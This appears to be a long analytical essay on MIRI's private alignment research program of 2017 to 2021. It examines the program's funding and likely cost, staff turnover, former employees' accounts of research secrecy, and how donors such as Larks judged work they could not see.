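| 2020 | $7.7 million | $7.6 million | unknown (20 in February) | $2.6–5.1 million |
| 2021 | $6.8 million | $25.8 million | unknown | $1.1–2.3 million |
| Total | $26.4 million | $49.3 million | | about $7–15 million |

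The staff numbers for 2017 and 2018 are inferred. In December 2019, MIRI expected its ninth addition in two years to bring the total to 20, which implies about 11 at the end of 2017. The three additions in 2018 were Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett. These figures all include people who worked on agent foundations or other projects.

MIRI spent more than it had planned in both 2018 and 2019. It forecast $2.8 million for 2018 and, by its own count, spent just over $3.75 million. The tax return gives a slightly lower figure, partly because accountants spread the cost of renovations over several years. MIRI put about $300,000 of the extra money into a new office and about $170,000 into internships, and it also paid for more recruiting workshops. For 2019, MIRI (2018) forecast between $4.4 million and $5.5 million, and it spent about $6 million. Bourgon later explained that spending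 had risen since 2017 mostly because the staff had doubled.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds work on the risks of AI. It recommended $3.75 million over three years in 2017 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017) and another $2.65 million over two years in February 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). The record grant of April 2020 was $7.7 million over two years. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, about 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021.

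Other donors gave smaller but still important amounts. In 2018, MIRI received $1.02 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, then its largest donation from an individual. That year it also received $529,000 in two grants recommended by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. In 2020, the fund gave another $100,000. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a total of $903,000.

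In 2021, the year after MIRI admitted failure, it received $25.8 million in contributions, more than in the previous four years combined. The summary figures do not identify the donors or their reasons, so they are not evidence that donors approved of the program or of how MIRI ended it. But MIRI clearly didn't need to keep defending the program to survive.

### What the program may have cost

MIRI has not published how much the private program cost. It came closest when it called the program its "largest focus over the last few years", though it added that it had run many other research programs at the same time.

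The estimate in the table assumes that the program accounted for between one third and two thirds of all spending in 2018, 2019 and 2020, including its share of overheads. For 2017, when the program was starting, and 2021, when MIRI was scaling it back, the assumed shares are half as large. The calculation is:

low estimate = 1/3 × $17.4 million + 1/6 × $8.9 million ≈ $7.3 million

high estimate = 2/3 × $17.4 million + 1/3 × $8.9 million ≈ $14.6 million

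These shares are guesses. One third would be plausible if the program was just the largest of many. Much more than two thirds is hard to justify, because MIRI was also paying for agent foundations, Evan Hubinger's public research and many workshops. The estimate also depends on how one counts Kmett's pay. ProPublica lists about $1.65 million for him from 2018 to 2021, far more than for anyone else at MIRI, and he spent much of his time on his own programming-language project.

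### What happened to the staff

MIRI did not say how many of the program's staff left, moved to other experiments, or stayed to try to rescue it. It attributed the departures to its move away from research those people were particularly suited to.

The tax returns suggest there was no mass departure. Total non-executive salaries fell by only about 4% in 2021, from $3.69 million to $3.53 million, and by another 15% in 2022, to $3.00 million. Kmett was by far MIRI's best-paid employee in 2021, at about $600,000, and he is missing from the list of highly paid staff for 2022. If he had left by then, his salary alone would account for that year's decrease. Fallenstein remained on the list through 2024. According to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles data from tax returns, MIRI had 32 employees in 2022, compared with 30 shortly before the pandemic.

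These numbers don't show what people were working on. MIRI could have kept nearly everyone and still ended most of the research, or replaced those who left with people who did other work.

### More open about opinions than about research

MIRI's leaders became more open in 2021. That autumn, MIRI (2021) began publishing long, often bleak conversations in which Yudkowsky and other researchers debated the future of AI and the difficulty of alignment. Yudkowsky thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising ideas for research that would change this. In an online session in September 2021, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked how he would reassign researchers if he were their dictator. He replied that the first answer that came to mind was "I don't know."

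Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, explained MIRI's position further in online comments in 2021 and 2022. He wrote that MIRI was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017 and continuing its older research on agent foundations, which some readers of the December 2020 update thought it was giving up.

Bensinger wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research efforts had failed. As he understood it, the problem was that "the fruit is being borne too slowly" for the work to make a decisive difference to humanity's survival. He did not think they saw all of MIRI's research as fruitless. He cautioned that neither had reviewed his comment and that he might be misrepresenting them.

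Bensinger's account is broader and gentler than Soares's. It covers MIRI's alignment research in general and allows for the possibility of useful results. If the private program had produced any, other researchers would probably have liked to see them. But Bensinger did not name any, and he was discussing several lines of research together, so he may have been thinking mainly of the public ones.

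He said MIRI had become more open because it was less sure than before which path was best, and because Yudkowsky and Soares had more time to explain their views now that they were not concentrating on their own alignment research. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever worked best. MIRI also intended to make sure anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope in them" could get funding. When asked about MIRI's organizational plan for solving alignment, he said it did not currently have one.

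MIRI even released a nearly unedited draft that Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about the standards an AGI project would need to meet, having tried for years to write a better version it liked. But its new openness was mainly about strategy, forecasts and the reasons alignment was difficult, and did not extend to the private program's technical content. That content would have been an obvious candidate for release too. If hundreds of people were about to try different approaches, even a rough description of one that MIRI had spent several years on could have helped them.

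### The change of strategy in 2024

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described the program as an "engineering-heavy set of alignment research directions" that had been its main focus from 2017 to 2020. After several years of exploring other options, it was making policy and communications its top priorities. It wanted to get governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and to explain the danger to a broad audience. Research, a portfolio of projects, was its third priority.

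In 2020, Soares thought that one program was moving too slowly to be ready before AGI. By 2024, MIRI had extended this argument to the whole field of alignment, which it thought very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. If the research cannot be sped up, the remaining option is to delay AGI, which an international halt would do.

The program's failure was only part of the reason for the change. MIRI also said that people, including people in government, had become much more willing to discuss extinction from AI since the release of ChatGPT, so it saw an opportunity that had not existed in 2020. A group with a promising technical plan could have pursued policy too, but MIRI had spent about three years looking for such a plan and had not found one that its leaders wanted to put first.

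### "Absolutely the right bet"

The most direct request for an account of MIRI's past research came from a reader in an online discussion of its 2025 fundraiser. The reader asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the previous several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested, MIRI could at least give their general type, the hours worked on them, whether they were still active and what had come of them.

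A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI did not publish such lists. He said MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and was looking for donors comfortable with that. He accepted that other donors should give MIRI less money.

The reader then asked which projects were successes, which were justifiable failures, and what donors could learn from them about the team's competence. Speaking for himself and not for MIRI, the employee named agent foundations and a recent book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as clear successes. His example of a failure was "the research push of 2020/2021", which he considered "absolutely the right bet" but said resulted in "(essentially) nothing". He described it as an ambitious project in which many people pursued a speculative idea that might have been amazing.

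It is unclear whether he meant the private program. The description fits it well, and MIRI has not announced the failure of any other research project of that size, but the dates fit badly. MIRI says the program was its main focus from 2017 through 2020, and by 2021 it was scaling the work back. He may have been remembering the end of the program instead of its beginning, or referring to one of the rescue attempts or new experiments that followed. The first seems somewhat more likely, but his remark is too vague to use as evidence about what the program produced.

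If he did mean the program, his verdict was harsher than those of Soares and Bensinger. A bet can be right and still lose, and a one-in-ten chance of solving alignment would have been worth far more than $15 million. Whether this defends the program depends on how likely success was, and MIRI never published a probability. The employee said that MIRI's staff seemed to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimated a project's chances, meaning that things they considered 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. Outsiders cannot check this. The nearest thing to a public test is Garrabrant's set of predictions for 2018, which were about different research and were too optimistic in three areas out of five.

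He also could not give a cost for each project. He said MIRI decided whether something was worth doing and then looked for the resources, rather than dividing up a fixed budget. MIRI may never have calculated what the private program cost.

As of late 2026, MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of what the researchers tried, where it went wrong and which of Soares's three explanations was correct. Six years should have been enough to form an opinion on which explanation was correct, even if MIRI still wanted to withhold the details.

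### How far to trust MIRI's account

MIRI's admission of failure is easy to believe. Soares was reporting the failure of ideas that he and Yudkowsky had helped develop, in an organization he ran, eight months after it had announced a record grant. No outsider could have forced him to. The earlier optimism also seems sincere, although MIRI expressed it while asking for money and recruits. Soares told donors about his disappointment in the middle of the 2019 fundraiser, and MIRI kept hiring and spending, as it would if it believed more researchers would speed up the work.

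Soares's sincerity doesn't make his technical judgments reliable. In December 2019, he knew the research as well as anyone, yet he expected exciting results that did not come. The explanation he gave a year later for the program's failure may have been no more accurate. His ideas helped start the program, he headed MIRI, which funded it, and he wrote its main public assessments. MIRI's official reports therefore contain no independent opinion of the work.

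## What people who worked at MIRI have said

Several people who worked at MIRI during the private program have written about it, and some of them disagree with its leaders. Their accounts contain much more about how the researchers worked than about what they found, because most of these people either were not part of the program or could not discuss its findings.

### The rule against asking colleagues

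Jessica Taylor gave the most detailed account. She joined MIRI in 2015 after a master's degree at Stanford, and her work there included logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI became very secretive about research around the time its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she "learned almost nothing" about them.

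She and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might then have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could introduce people working on similar things.

Suppose two researchers are both studying how to limit a search process. In most research groups, one of them would mention it at lunch and they would compare notes. Under the rule Taylor described, they would first have to tell the executive, who would have to notice the overlap and introduce them. MIRI had about 11 researchers at the end of 2017, or about 55 possible pairs. An executive who understood the research could probably keep track of that many, but would easily miss the connections nobody expected, which were the ones that had encouraged Soares in 2018.

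Taylor had left by July 2017, so she probably saw only the first few months of the program. MIRI announced the nondisclosed-by-default policy about sixteen months later, and nearly half of the 20 research staff it expected to have at the end of 2019 arrived after she left. Her account is therefore good evidence about how the secrecy began, but she could not have known from her own experience whether the rule lasted.

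In 2018, Soares praised closed sessions where colleagues shared ideas freely, which are hard to combine with a ban on asking colleagues about their work. MIRI may have dropped the ban by then, or it may have encouraged free discussion within each project while keeping the projects apart.

In 2017, the caution also extended beyond technical results to forecasts. Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when somebody would develop advanced AI, and people discouraged her, saying that serious public discussion of the subject would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. The reasons MIRI gave for secrecy in 2018 concerned new insights that might help people build AI, and a forecast contains few such insights.

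### How reliable Taylor's account is

Taylor wrote four years after the events. A former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organization, had just published an account of psychological harm there, and Taylor compared it point by point with her own experience. She said this helped prompt her memory, but it may also have led her to remember mostly the things that matched.

She had also been in conflict with MIRI's leaders. She thought AGI was further away than they did, and she later said that in 2017 she had been a "dissident" who tried to gather a splinter group. But she said she had done some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google. She also worried that criticizing MIRI would damage friendships and her chances of funding, which would be a reason to soften her account.

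In October 2017, a few months after leaving, Taylor had a psychotic episode and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believes MIRI's secrecy contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put more of the blame on the influence of a group of MIRI's critics she had belonged to. Taylor disputed this at length in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Their disagreement has little bearing on whether MIRI told researchers not to ask about each other's work.

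Soares replied to the first post in a comment. He thought that Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them", but he recognized some of the conversations and felt that she had misunderstood him. She had written that he often spoke of a need to create a human emulation using nanotechnology designed by an AI. Soares said that this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that when he said "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered "regular miscommunications" like this in the period before she left. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his comment to her post.

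Soares objected to how Taylor had interpreted what people said. A plain instruction not to ask certain questions is harder to misinterpret than a discussion of how to save the world, and he did not dispute her description of that instruction. He did not confirm it either, and he said he was not planning to engage in much back-and-forth.

His complaint is more relevant to a claim in Taylor's second post. She wrote that one exchange at MIRI had implied that the organization already knew of a working design for AGI, and that she could come up with one herself just by thinking, without hints. She considered this ridiculous. If MIRI's leaders did believe it, that would help explain their secrecy. But Taylor inferred this from a conversation, so her account is weak evidence that anyone at MIRI had such a design or even thought they did.

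### The comparison with classified work

Some readers of Taylor's first post were shocked that a small research group would keep secrets from its own members. One of them thought people who understood the alignment problem should be as productive as possible, and so should be able to talk to each other without asking permission.

Others replied that such rules were normal in military and intelligence work. People with security clearances often cannot tell their own teammates about a project, and sometimes cannot admit that it exists. The aim is to limit the damage when somebody makes a mistake, which even trustworthy people occasionally do. Another reader added that by the time researchers know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start being careful.

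Taylor answered that MIRI's rule hid almost nothing. Researchers could already refuse to describe a secret project, so the ban on asking concealed only who had one, and nobody could work out how to build AI from that. She argued that MIRI should have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was. She called the actual rule "strictly dominated" by this alternative, meaning that it was worse in some respects and better in none.

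She was probably right that her version was better, although "strictly dominated" is a bit too strong. In a group of 11, colleagues know each other's specialties, so hearing that a particular person has started secret work could hint at its subject. It could also tell a spy whose computer to break into. The benefits of keeping the person's name secret still seem small compared with the harm of discouraging ordinary conversation about research.

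Taylor inferred that the rule served some other purpose, such as keeping people isolated and easier to control. She said this might have happened without anyone intending it. But organizations often adopt clumsy rules by accident, especially when they are new to secrecy, as MIRI was in 2017. One reader had the impression that many researchers preferred to say little because it was simpler than remembering exactly what they could discuss. Taylor replied that the rule was mandatory.

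The comparison with classified work also does not address Taylor's more general objection in *Occupational Infohazards*. To judge whether MIRI needed so much secrecy, an employee had to know what the secrecy was protecting, and the secrecy prevented that. Governments partly deal with the same problem by giving some legislators and inspectors access to secrets, but Taylor had to rely on the judgment of the people who had made the rules.

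### Buck Shlegeris, a participant

Buck Shlegeris was much closer to the research than Taylor. He joined MIRI in the early years of the program and spent about half his time on technical work, most of it nondisclosed. He spent the other half recruiting. He conducted most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers, handled admissions to its workshops and taught at them. When he took questions from the public in November 2019, he said that he was giving his own views and would not, as a rule, check his answers with anyone else at MIRI. He also said that he could not answer many questions about the private work.

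Shlegeris said more about why he had joined. He had tried to evaluate MIRI's approach to alignment by reading what was available online, and thought he had done "a pretty bad job" of it. He accepted the job "without a strong inside view model of why their work made sense"; he had not worked out for himself why it should succeed. Soares's thoughts on computer science and physics had impressed him deeply, and Yudkowsky seemed very smart from his writing. Shlegeris also knew functional programming and could help with recruiting, so he thought he would be more useful at MIRI than elsewhere.

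These are sensible reasons to take a job, and he must have learned more about the research once he was there. But they show that at least one person who worked on the private research, and recruited others, started out by trusting its leaders. If many of his colleagues joined for similar reasons, their confidence in the program was not entirely independent of Soares's and Yudkowsky's.

In 2019, Shlegeris was recruiting for MIRI and had an obvious reason to present it favorably. He no longer has that reason. He is now chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization where he has worked on alignment since mid-2021, according to his staff profile (Redwood Research, *Buck Shlegeris*). In a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, published in January 2026, he described the field as it was in 2021. He said that MIRI had "kind of given up on" the technical research it had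 been doing. He called this research "the big thing that they'd been doing" and said he had been working on it too (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*).

Shlegeris did not name the private program, but his description fits it better than anything else. "Kind of" is also consistent with MIRI's statement that it continued some of the work on a smaller scale through 2022, though an AI edited the published transcript for clarity, so the exact wording is weak evidence. The remark is useful mainly because it comes from someone who did the work and no longer depends on MIRI. It supports Soares's statement that the program had lost its central place, but Shlegeris made it in passing while discussing Redwood's history, and he gave no reason for the failure.

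### Edward Kmett, around the edges

Edward Kmett's comments are the most positive. He was still at MIRI, as its best-paid employee, when he wrote to a man MIRI had considered hiring, in about the spring of 2020. He said that he had very much enjoyed working with MIRI and that Soares had given him a lot of freedom to choose what to work on.

He explained his position with a piece of geometry. Imagine the direction in which he was trying to push the world as one arrow, a, and MIRI's direction as another, b. Their dot product is

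a · b = |a| |b| cos θ

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. It measures how far a push in one direction also counts as a push in the other. Kmett thought that working around the edges of MIRI's research currently made this number as large as possible. In other words, he could help MIRI more by working very effectively in a slightly different direction than by working less effectively in exactly the same one.

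Part of the reason was Kmett's need for outside feedback. The point is more persuasive from him than from a critic, because he was happy at MIRI. However, he was talking about programming tools, which other programmers have to try out. Private mathematical research may need less feedback of that kind.

When one of the private projects came close to his expertise, Kmett might suggest a different way of looking at the problem, or offer a software library or an introduction to somebody useful. He must therefore have known something about what several of these projects needed. So by 2020, at least a senior employee whom Soares trusted could learn something about his colleagues' private work. MIRI may have relaxed the rule Taylor described, or an executive may have been making introductions, as the rule intended.

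He also attended eight to ten of MIRI's recruiting workshops. He wanted to learn how to talk to functional programmers about AI safety without giving them a wrong impression of MIRI.

### Staff who worked on other things

Abram Demski, who was at MIRI from about 2017 until 2024, made the most direct criticism of secrecy as a way of doing research. When he left, he wrote that he felt somewhat burned out from highly secretive work, and that such work lacks the feedback loops of public research. He had the impression that this slows research down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI".

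After about six years of experience with the policy, Demski contradicted Soares's prediction of a speed-up. He accepted that some work should be secret, roughly work on dangerous capabilities, but he found it hard to see how secret research could do any good in the end. People at MIRI had always had the idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never learned quite what.

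Demski did not say whether any of his secret work belonged to the private program. He had just lost his job and was asking readers to fund research he hoped to do more openly. This gave him a reason to stress the advantages of openness, though he could have done so without saying he disagreed with people at MIRI. His criticism probably applies to the program too, because its researchers also had few outsiders to correct them.

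Evan Hubinger had an agreement with MIRI that his research would be public, which exempted him from the policy that troubled Demski. When he left after three years for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Why I’m joining Anthropic* that he had nothing in particular against MIRI. Because he was exempt, his lack of complaint does little to defend the policy.

Thomas Kwa joined MIRI after it had scaled the program back. In the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he said that he worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, full time for about the first six months and quarter time after that. His team, which grew from three people to six, first tried to characterize the "sharp left turn", MIRI's name for the possibility that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. The team later looked for more fundamental insights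 into how an idealized goal-directed mind would think.

Soares mentored the team by talking with them for about four hours a day during one week in every six, which Kwa called "a pretty strange format". If these were five-day weeks, the team had about 20 hours with him and then went five weeks without a regular meeting. Researchers can get a lot done in five uninterrupted weeks, but they can also spend most of that time on an idea their mentor would have rejected on the first day. The arrangement is surprising because MIRI had praised faster feedback in 2020. Kwa's team was a separate project with mostly new people, so his account is evidence about how Soares supervised research in 2022 and 2023, not about how he ran the private program.

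### What staff could and could not say

The former staff who discussed secrecy differ in how much they minded it, but Taylor, Kmett and Demski all thought it kept researchers from getting useful help or criticism. They are probably right, since they had very different relations with MIRI and Kmett was defending it. Demski and Soares disagree mainly about whether the benefits of secrecy made up for this loss. Both relied on their own impressions, but Soares was making a prediction at the start, while Demski was looking back.

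None of these people explained why the private program failed. The staff who could talk about it most freely generally knew the least about it. Taylor left too early to know and was not told about the secret projects, while Kmett worked mostly on his own software. Shlegeris knew the work firsthand but has said almost nothing publicly about its content.

Most of the people who know the program best have not discussed it publicly. Benya Fallenstein does not appear to have published an account, and neither do the engineers MIRI hired to build its software. Taylor mentioned another former employee, who left in about 2020 or 2021 and agreed that MIRI was acting against its original mission, but she gave no name or details. Former staff with a grievance or new work to promote are also more likely to write about an old employer than those who moved on.

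This silence is weak evidence of what researchers thought of their work, because those who had promised confidentiality would say nothing whether they thought the ideas were dangerous or worthless.

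## How outsiders judged work they could not see

MIRI's staff could tell outsiders very little about the private program. Donors still had to decide whether to fund it, and researchers had to decide whether to apply for a job there, wait for its results or plan their own work as if it did not exist. Between 2018 and 2020, outsiders had five main kinds of evidence about the program.

| Evidence | What outsiders could learn from it |
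|---|---|
| MIRI's yearly reports | Roughly how hopeful its leaders were |
| New staff | Which skills the work required |
| Total spending | The most the program could have cost |
| Public papers and posts | How good MIRI's researchers were at other research |
| The founders' earlier record | How good their judgment had been on other questions |

Most of this was evidence about the people rather than the research. For example, anyone could see that MIRI had hired Kmett, who later became head of software at the AI hardware company Groq, but he worked mostly on a project of his own. Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had warned about advanced AI long before most researchers took the subject seriously, which suggests that he was good at noticing a neglected problem, but solving it takes different abilities.

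Outsiders did not know which problems the researchers were working on, what they had found, what objections their colleagues had raised, or what would make MIRI stop.

### The missing paper on tiling agents

In 2018, MIRI promised one result that outsiders could have checked, Soares's paper on the tiling agents problem. Although the result belonged to agent foundations, at least one reader took it as a sign that the new way of working was productive.

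The problem comes from a theorem in logic. Suppose an AI system takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's proofs in advance, so it needs a general assurance that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem says that for any statement P, and any T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

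if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P

The system can therefore have this assurance about a statement only if it can already prove the statement. It could instead build a successor whose weaker axioms it can show to be reliable, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last. Soares's result was supposed to avoid this.

The paper had not appeared by December 2019, when a supporter of MIRI mentioned it in an online discussion and said he trusted that Soares was telling the truth. MIRI does not appear to have published it since.

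Danger probably doesn't explain why the paper never appeared, because MIRI had already decided that the result could be public. Soares may have found a mistake, lost interest or never found time to write it up. The last would fit his view that exposition was a poor use of researchers' time. The missing paper is therefore weak evidence against the result. But without it, outsiders never got to check the one specific technical achievement MIRI had announced from those years of Soares's work, even though a proof is unusually easy to check because readers can judge the argument without trusting its author.

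### Larks and the yearly charity comparison

The most thorough outside assessments came from a donor who writes under the name Larks. Once a year from 2016 to 2021, he reviewed the organizations working on AI safety to help other donors choose between them. He worked in finance and compared his role to a securities analyst's.

His method was to read what each organization had published during the year, judge how good it was and compare it with the organization's budget. He concentrated on papers because they were easier to measure than outreach. He also estimated how urgently each organization needed money:

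years of reserves = (cash + pledged grants) / next year's budget

Larks thought donors without inside knowledge should rely mainly on an organization's past output. In his view, people who know the founders should fund a new organization. As it matures and produces results that strangers can verify, it can start raising money from them too. MIRI moved in the opposite direction when it adopted its nondisclosure policy. It was 18 years old and had a long public record, but from then on a donor needed personal knowledge to judge most of its new work.

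He was not hostile to MIRI. He had been a summer fellow there when it had a different name, had friends on its staff and had given it money for many years. He also wrote that MIRI had been very generous with its time in helping him understand its work.

### The 2018 review

Larks published his 2018 review the month after MIRI announced the policy. He had understood that the secret research would mostly add to MIRI's existing programs, and was surprised that nearly everything would now be private. He also knew that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he suggested that perhaps everyone had forgotten about it.

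He thought MIRI might well be right to keep secrets. If saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and he could not think of anyone much better. He also did not want donors to pressure researchers into publishing something dangerous. However, donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets will eventually fund a fraud.

Larks considered three ways out of this dilemma. Donors could rely on researchers whose moral principles they understood and trusted completely, but he did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organizations, met that standard. Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. Or a few large donors could read the private research and tell everyone else whether it was worth supporting. He allowed that MIRI might already be doing this without his knowledge.

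The last idea was the best of the three, because it would have let somebody outside MIRI judge the research without making it public. It would have worked only if the donors had enough technical knowledge or hired someone who did. They would also have needed to be independent, since a donor who had already given millions of dollars might have been reluctant to report that the work was poor.

Larks encoded his own donation decisions with a simple cipher, replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In 2018 he wrote that he could not "in good faith" give to MIRI that year because it disclosed so little. He added that it already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organization he reviewed, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

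### Silence with several explanations

In his 2019 review, Larks repeated the argument and extended it slightly. An organization that had made dangerous discoveries would publish nothing, but so would one that had "failed to produce anything publishable", one whose members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or one that was hiding misconduct. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested to him that they at least believed their work was important. But he thought many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on pointless projects.

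Probability theory makes the point clearer. A donor who learns that a group has published nothing should update as follows:

new odds that the work is good = old odds × P(silence if good) / P(silence if bad)

Because MIRI kept nearly all its research private, its silence was hardly evidence of how well that research was going, so donors were left with whatever they had believed before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among groups that publish freely, 10% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones would publish nothing in a given year. A year of silence then divides the odds that such a group is good by five. For a group that keeps nearly everything private, the figures might be 95% and 100%, and silence lowers the odds by only about 5%.

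Adopting the policy could itself have been evidence that MIRI had no results, if groups without results are especially likely to choose secrecy. One reader of the review argued against this suspicion, noting that MIRI had taken almost six months to decide whether to publish logical induction, a real result. MIRI had evidently worried about disclosure even when it had an impressive result.

Larks also gave little weight to MIRI's statement that its progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, because he thought differences in how organizations describe their own success mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" their leaders are. This is a good reason not to compare MIRI's report with another organization's, but it is less persuasive for comparing MIRI's reports from different years. Soares had written the main assessments in both 2018 and 2019, so his personality was unlikely to explain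 any noticeable drop in enthusiasm. The same reader replied that a somewhat negative report in the middle of a fundraiser did not look like an attempt to mislead donors. In retrospect, the modest disappointment MIRI expressed in that report was the best public warning that the program was in trouble.

Larks again decided not to give to MIRI. In the same review, he discussed Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit studying how to divide difficult tasks into small pieces that people could easily check. Ought had first tried to have distributed teams produce answers this way, and had since moved to the easier task of evaluating answers. Larks thought the first approach had not worked as well as Ought had hoped, but he planned to give Ought money. He wrote that donors should not hold negative results against an organization, because such results are valuable and all progress in this field might come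 from long shots.

This donor therefore kept supporting Ought after a disappointment he could see, but MIRI lost his support because of its secrecy. One donor's choices cannot show how donors in general would have reacted to bad news from MIRI, but they suggest that it could have reported a failed approach without losing donors who read research carefully.

### What Larks said as the program ended

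| Review | Public works by MIRI that he discussed individually | MIRI's estimated reserves | His decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | 1.5 years | Could not give, because of the lack of disclosure |
| 2019 | 2 | 1.4 years | Could not give, for the same reason |
| 2020 | 3 | 2.1 years | Could not support it without tangible evidence |
| 2021 | 4 | 5.2 years | Gave elsewhere, without mentioning MIRI in his explanation |

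The number of works is a poor measure of their quality. Larks called *Risks from Learned Optimization*, one of the two works from 2019, excellent. In 2020 he noted that MIRI ranked third in technical AI safety in a count of citations from 2016 to 2020. He wrote that it seemed to have good people and a good record, and that the little it released was strong. But he was unwilling to support a large organization for many years without more evidence.

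He published this judgment shortly before MIRI announced that the private program had largely failed, so hindsight did not influence it. He did not predict the failure either. He declined to donate because he could not evaluate the work, and he would presumably have declined even if it had been going very well.

On Christmas Day Larks added a note about MIRI's announcement, in which he described the disappointing research as "fundamental agent foundation 'deconfusion'". This was a mistake, or at least very misleading, since agent foundations was MIRI's older, mostly public work. Larks had followed MIRI for about a decade and read its publications every year. If he could confuse the private research with agent foundations, most donors probably could too.

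By his 2021 review, Larks had the distinction right. He wrote that MIRI was winding down the projects it had launched in 2017 and that most of its engineering staff had left as a result. This is more specific than anything in MIRI's own announcement. Larks had shown MIRI a draft, so it had a chance to correct him. The claim about staff leaving is a little surprising because MIRI's total salaries fell only slightly that year, but the engineers may have been a small part of the payroll or have left late in the year.

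The failure did not change his opinion of MIRI much, because he had never given it much credit for the secret research. He also disclosed that by then he had many conflicts of interest, which he could not describe individually, and asked readers not to treat his choices as recommendations.

Some of his money may have reached MIRI anyway. In 2019 he planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made a small grant to MIRI the following year. He later wrote that donors could think of the fund's support for large organizations they would not have chosen as a mild "tax".

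### Had anyone checked the open work?

In a long LessWrong discussion of the 2019 review, the reader who had defended MIRI's motives also argued that secrecy had changed less than Larks thought. He wrote that when MIRI published freely, most of academia and industry had taken no interest in its work. A few independent thinkers, such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with it. But Christiano and Dai had mostly said they did not see why it would succeed, and the reader thought it unlikely that either would ever have proved it must fail.

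He had a point about how little attention outsiders paid. Publication makes criticism possible but does not guarantee it, because busy researchers often do not read each other's papers. Even careful readers find it hard to tell which papers matter. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, alexflint asked which research from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the understanding of AI safety, and found such questions "fearsomely difficult" to answer even years later. A commenter on the post said someone at MIRI had told her he read almost nobody else's work, which she thought was normal for people doing deep research.

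Another participant in the 2019 discussion had a good counterexample. Outside checking was rare, but it had influenced MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which had arranged for people to evaluate MIRI's published work. The evaluators were unimpressed at first, but Open Philanthropy became much more willing to support MIRI after its logical induction result. The defender agreed, and said this was one reason he wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years.

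The defender's own trust in MIRI did not depend on such checks. He had endorsed donating to it for years without understanding most of its technical papers. He trusted its leaders because they had recognized the danger of AI early and reasoned about it in a way he found sensible. *Embedded Agency* was the first publication that made him feel he understood what the technical research was for. Before that, he had spent a lot of time trying to follow the unfinished work. He thought he had wasted most of that time, so he was willing to wait another three or four years for a good explanation.

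Someone who judges MIRI this way loses little when it stops publishing, but has almost no way to notice if its research stops working. Larks distrusted this approach more generally. In 2020 he wrote that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area looked for a brilliant person who understood the problem and funded them. He saw some merit in this but worried it favored skilled talkers and the funders' friends. The disagreement was mainly about whether good judgment on one question predicts success on another. It probably does to some extent, but recognizing a danger is a very different task from inventing an alternative to gradient descent.

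The defender also teased Larks for complaining in successive paragraphs that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding the best research in the field. The complaints are compatible, because Larks did not know which was true and either would be a problem. Donors were wasting their money if the research was bad, and hiding good research would make the field look less productive and less attractive to newcomers than it was.

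### Judging MIRI by its public work alone

A researcher whose work MIRI funded thought it was fair for donors to judge an organization only by what it published, but saw no reason to disqualify one for keeping other work private. She compared the private research to management overhead. Donors would prefer less of it, other things being equal, but an organization with high overhead can still be the best choice if it produces enough.

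This approach is more practical than it may sound, because it requires no guess about the secret work. If a share h of the budget pays for hidden research, the rest must make up for it. To match an organization that publishes everything, the visible part must produce

1 / (1 − h)

times as much value per dollar. If the private program used between one third and two thirds of MIRI's budget, which is only a guess, its other work had to be 1.5 to 3 times as productive as the alternatives. The true requirement was higher, since MIRI also kept most of its other research private. A donor who greatly admired *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Embedded Agency* could still have thought that MIRI met it.

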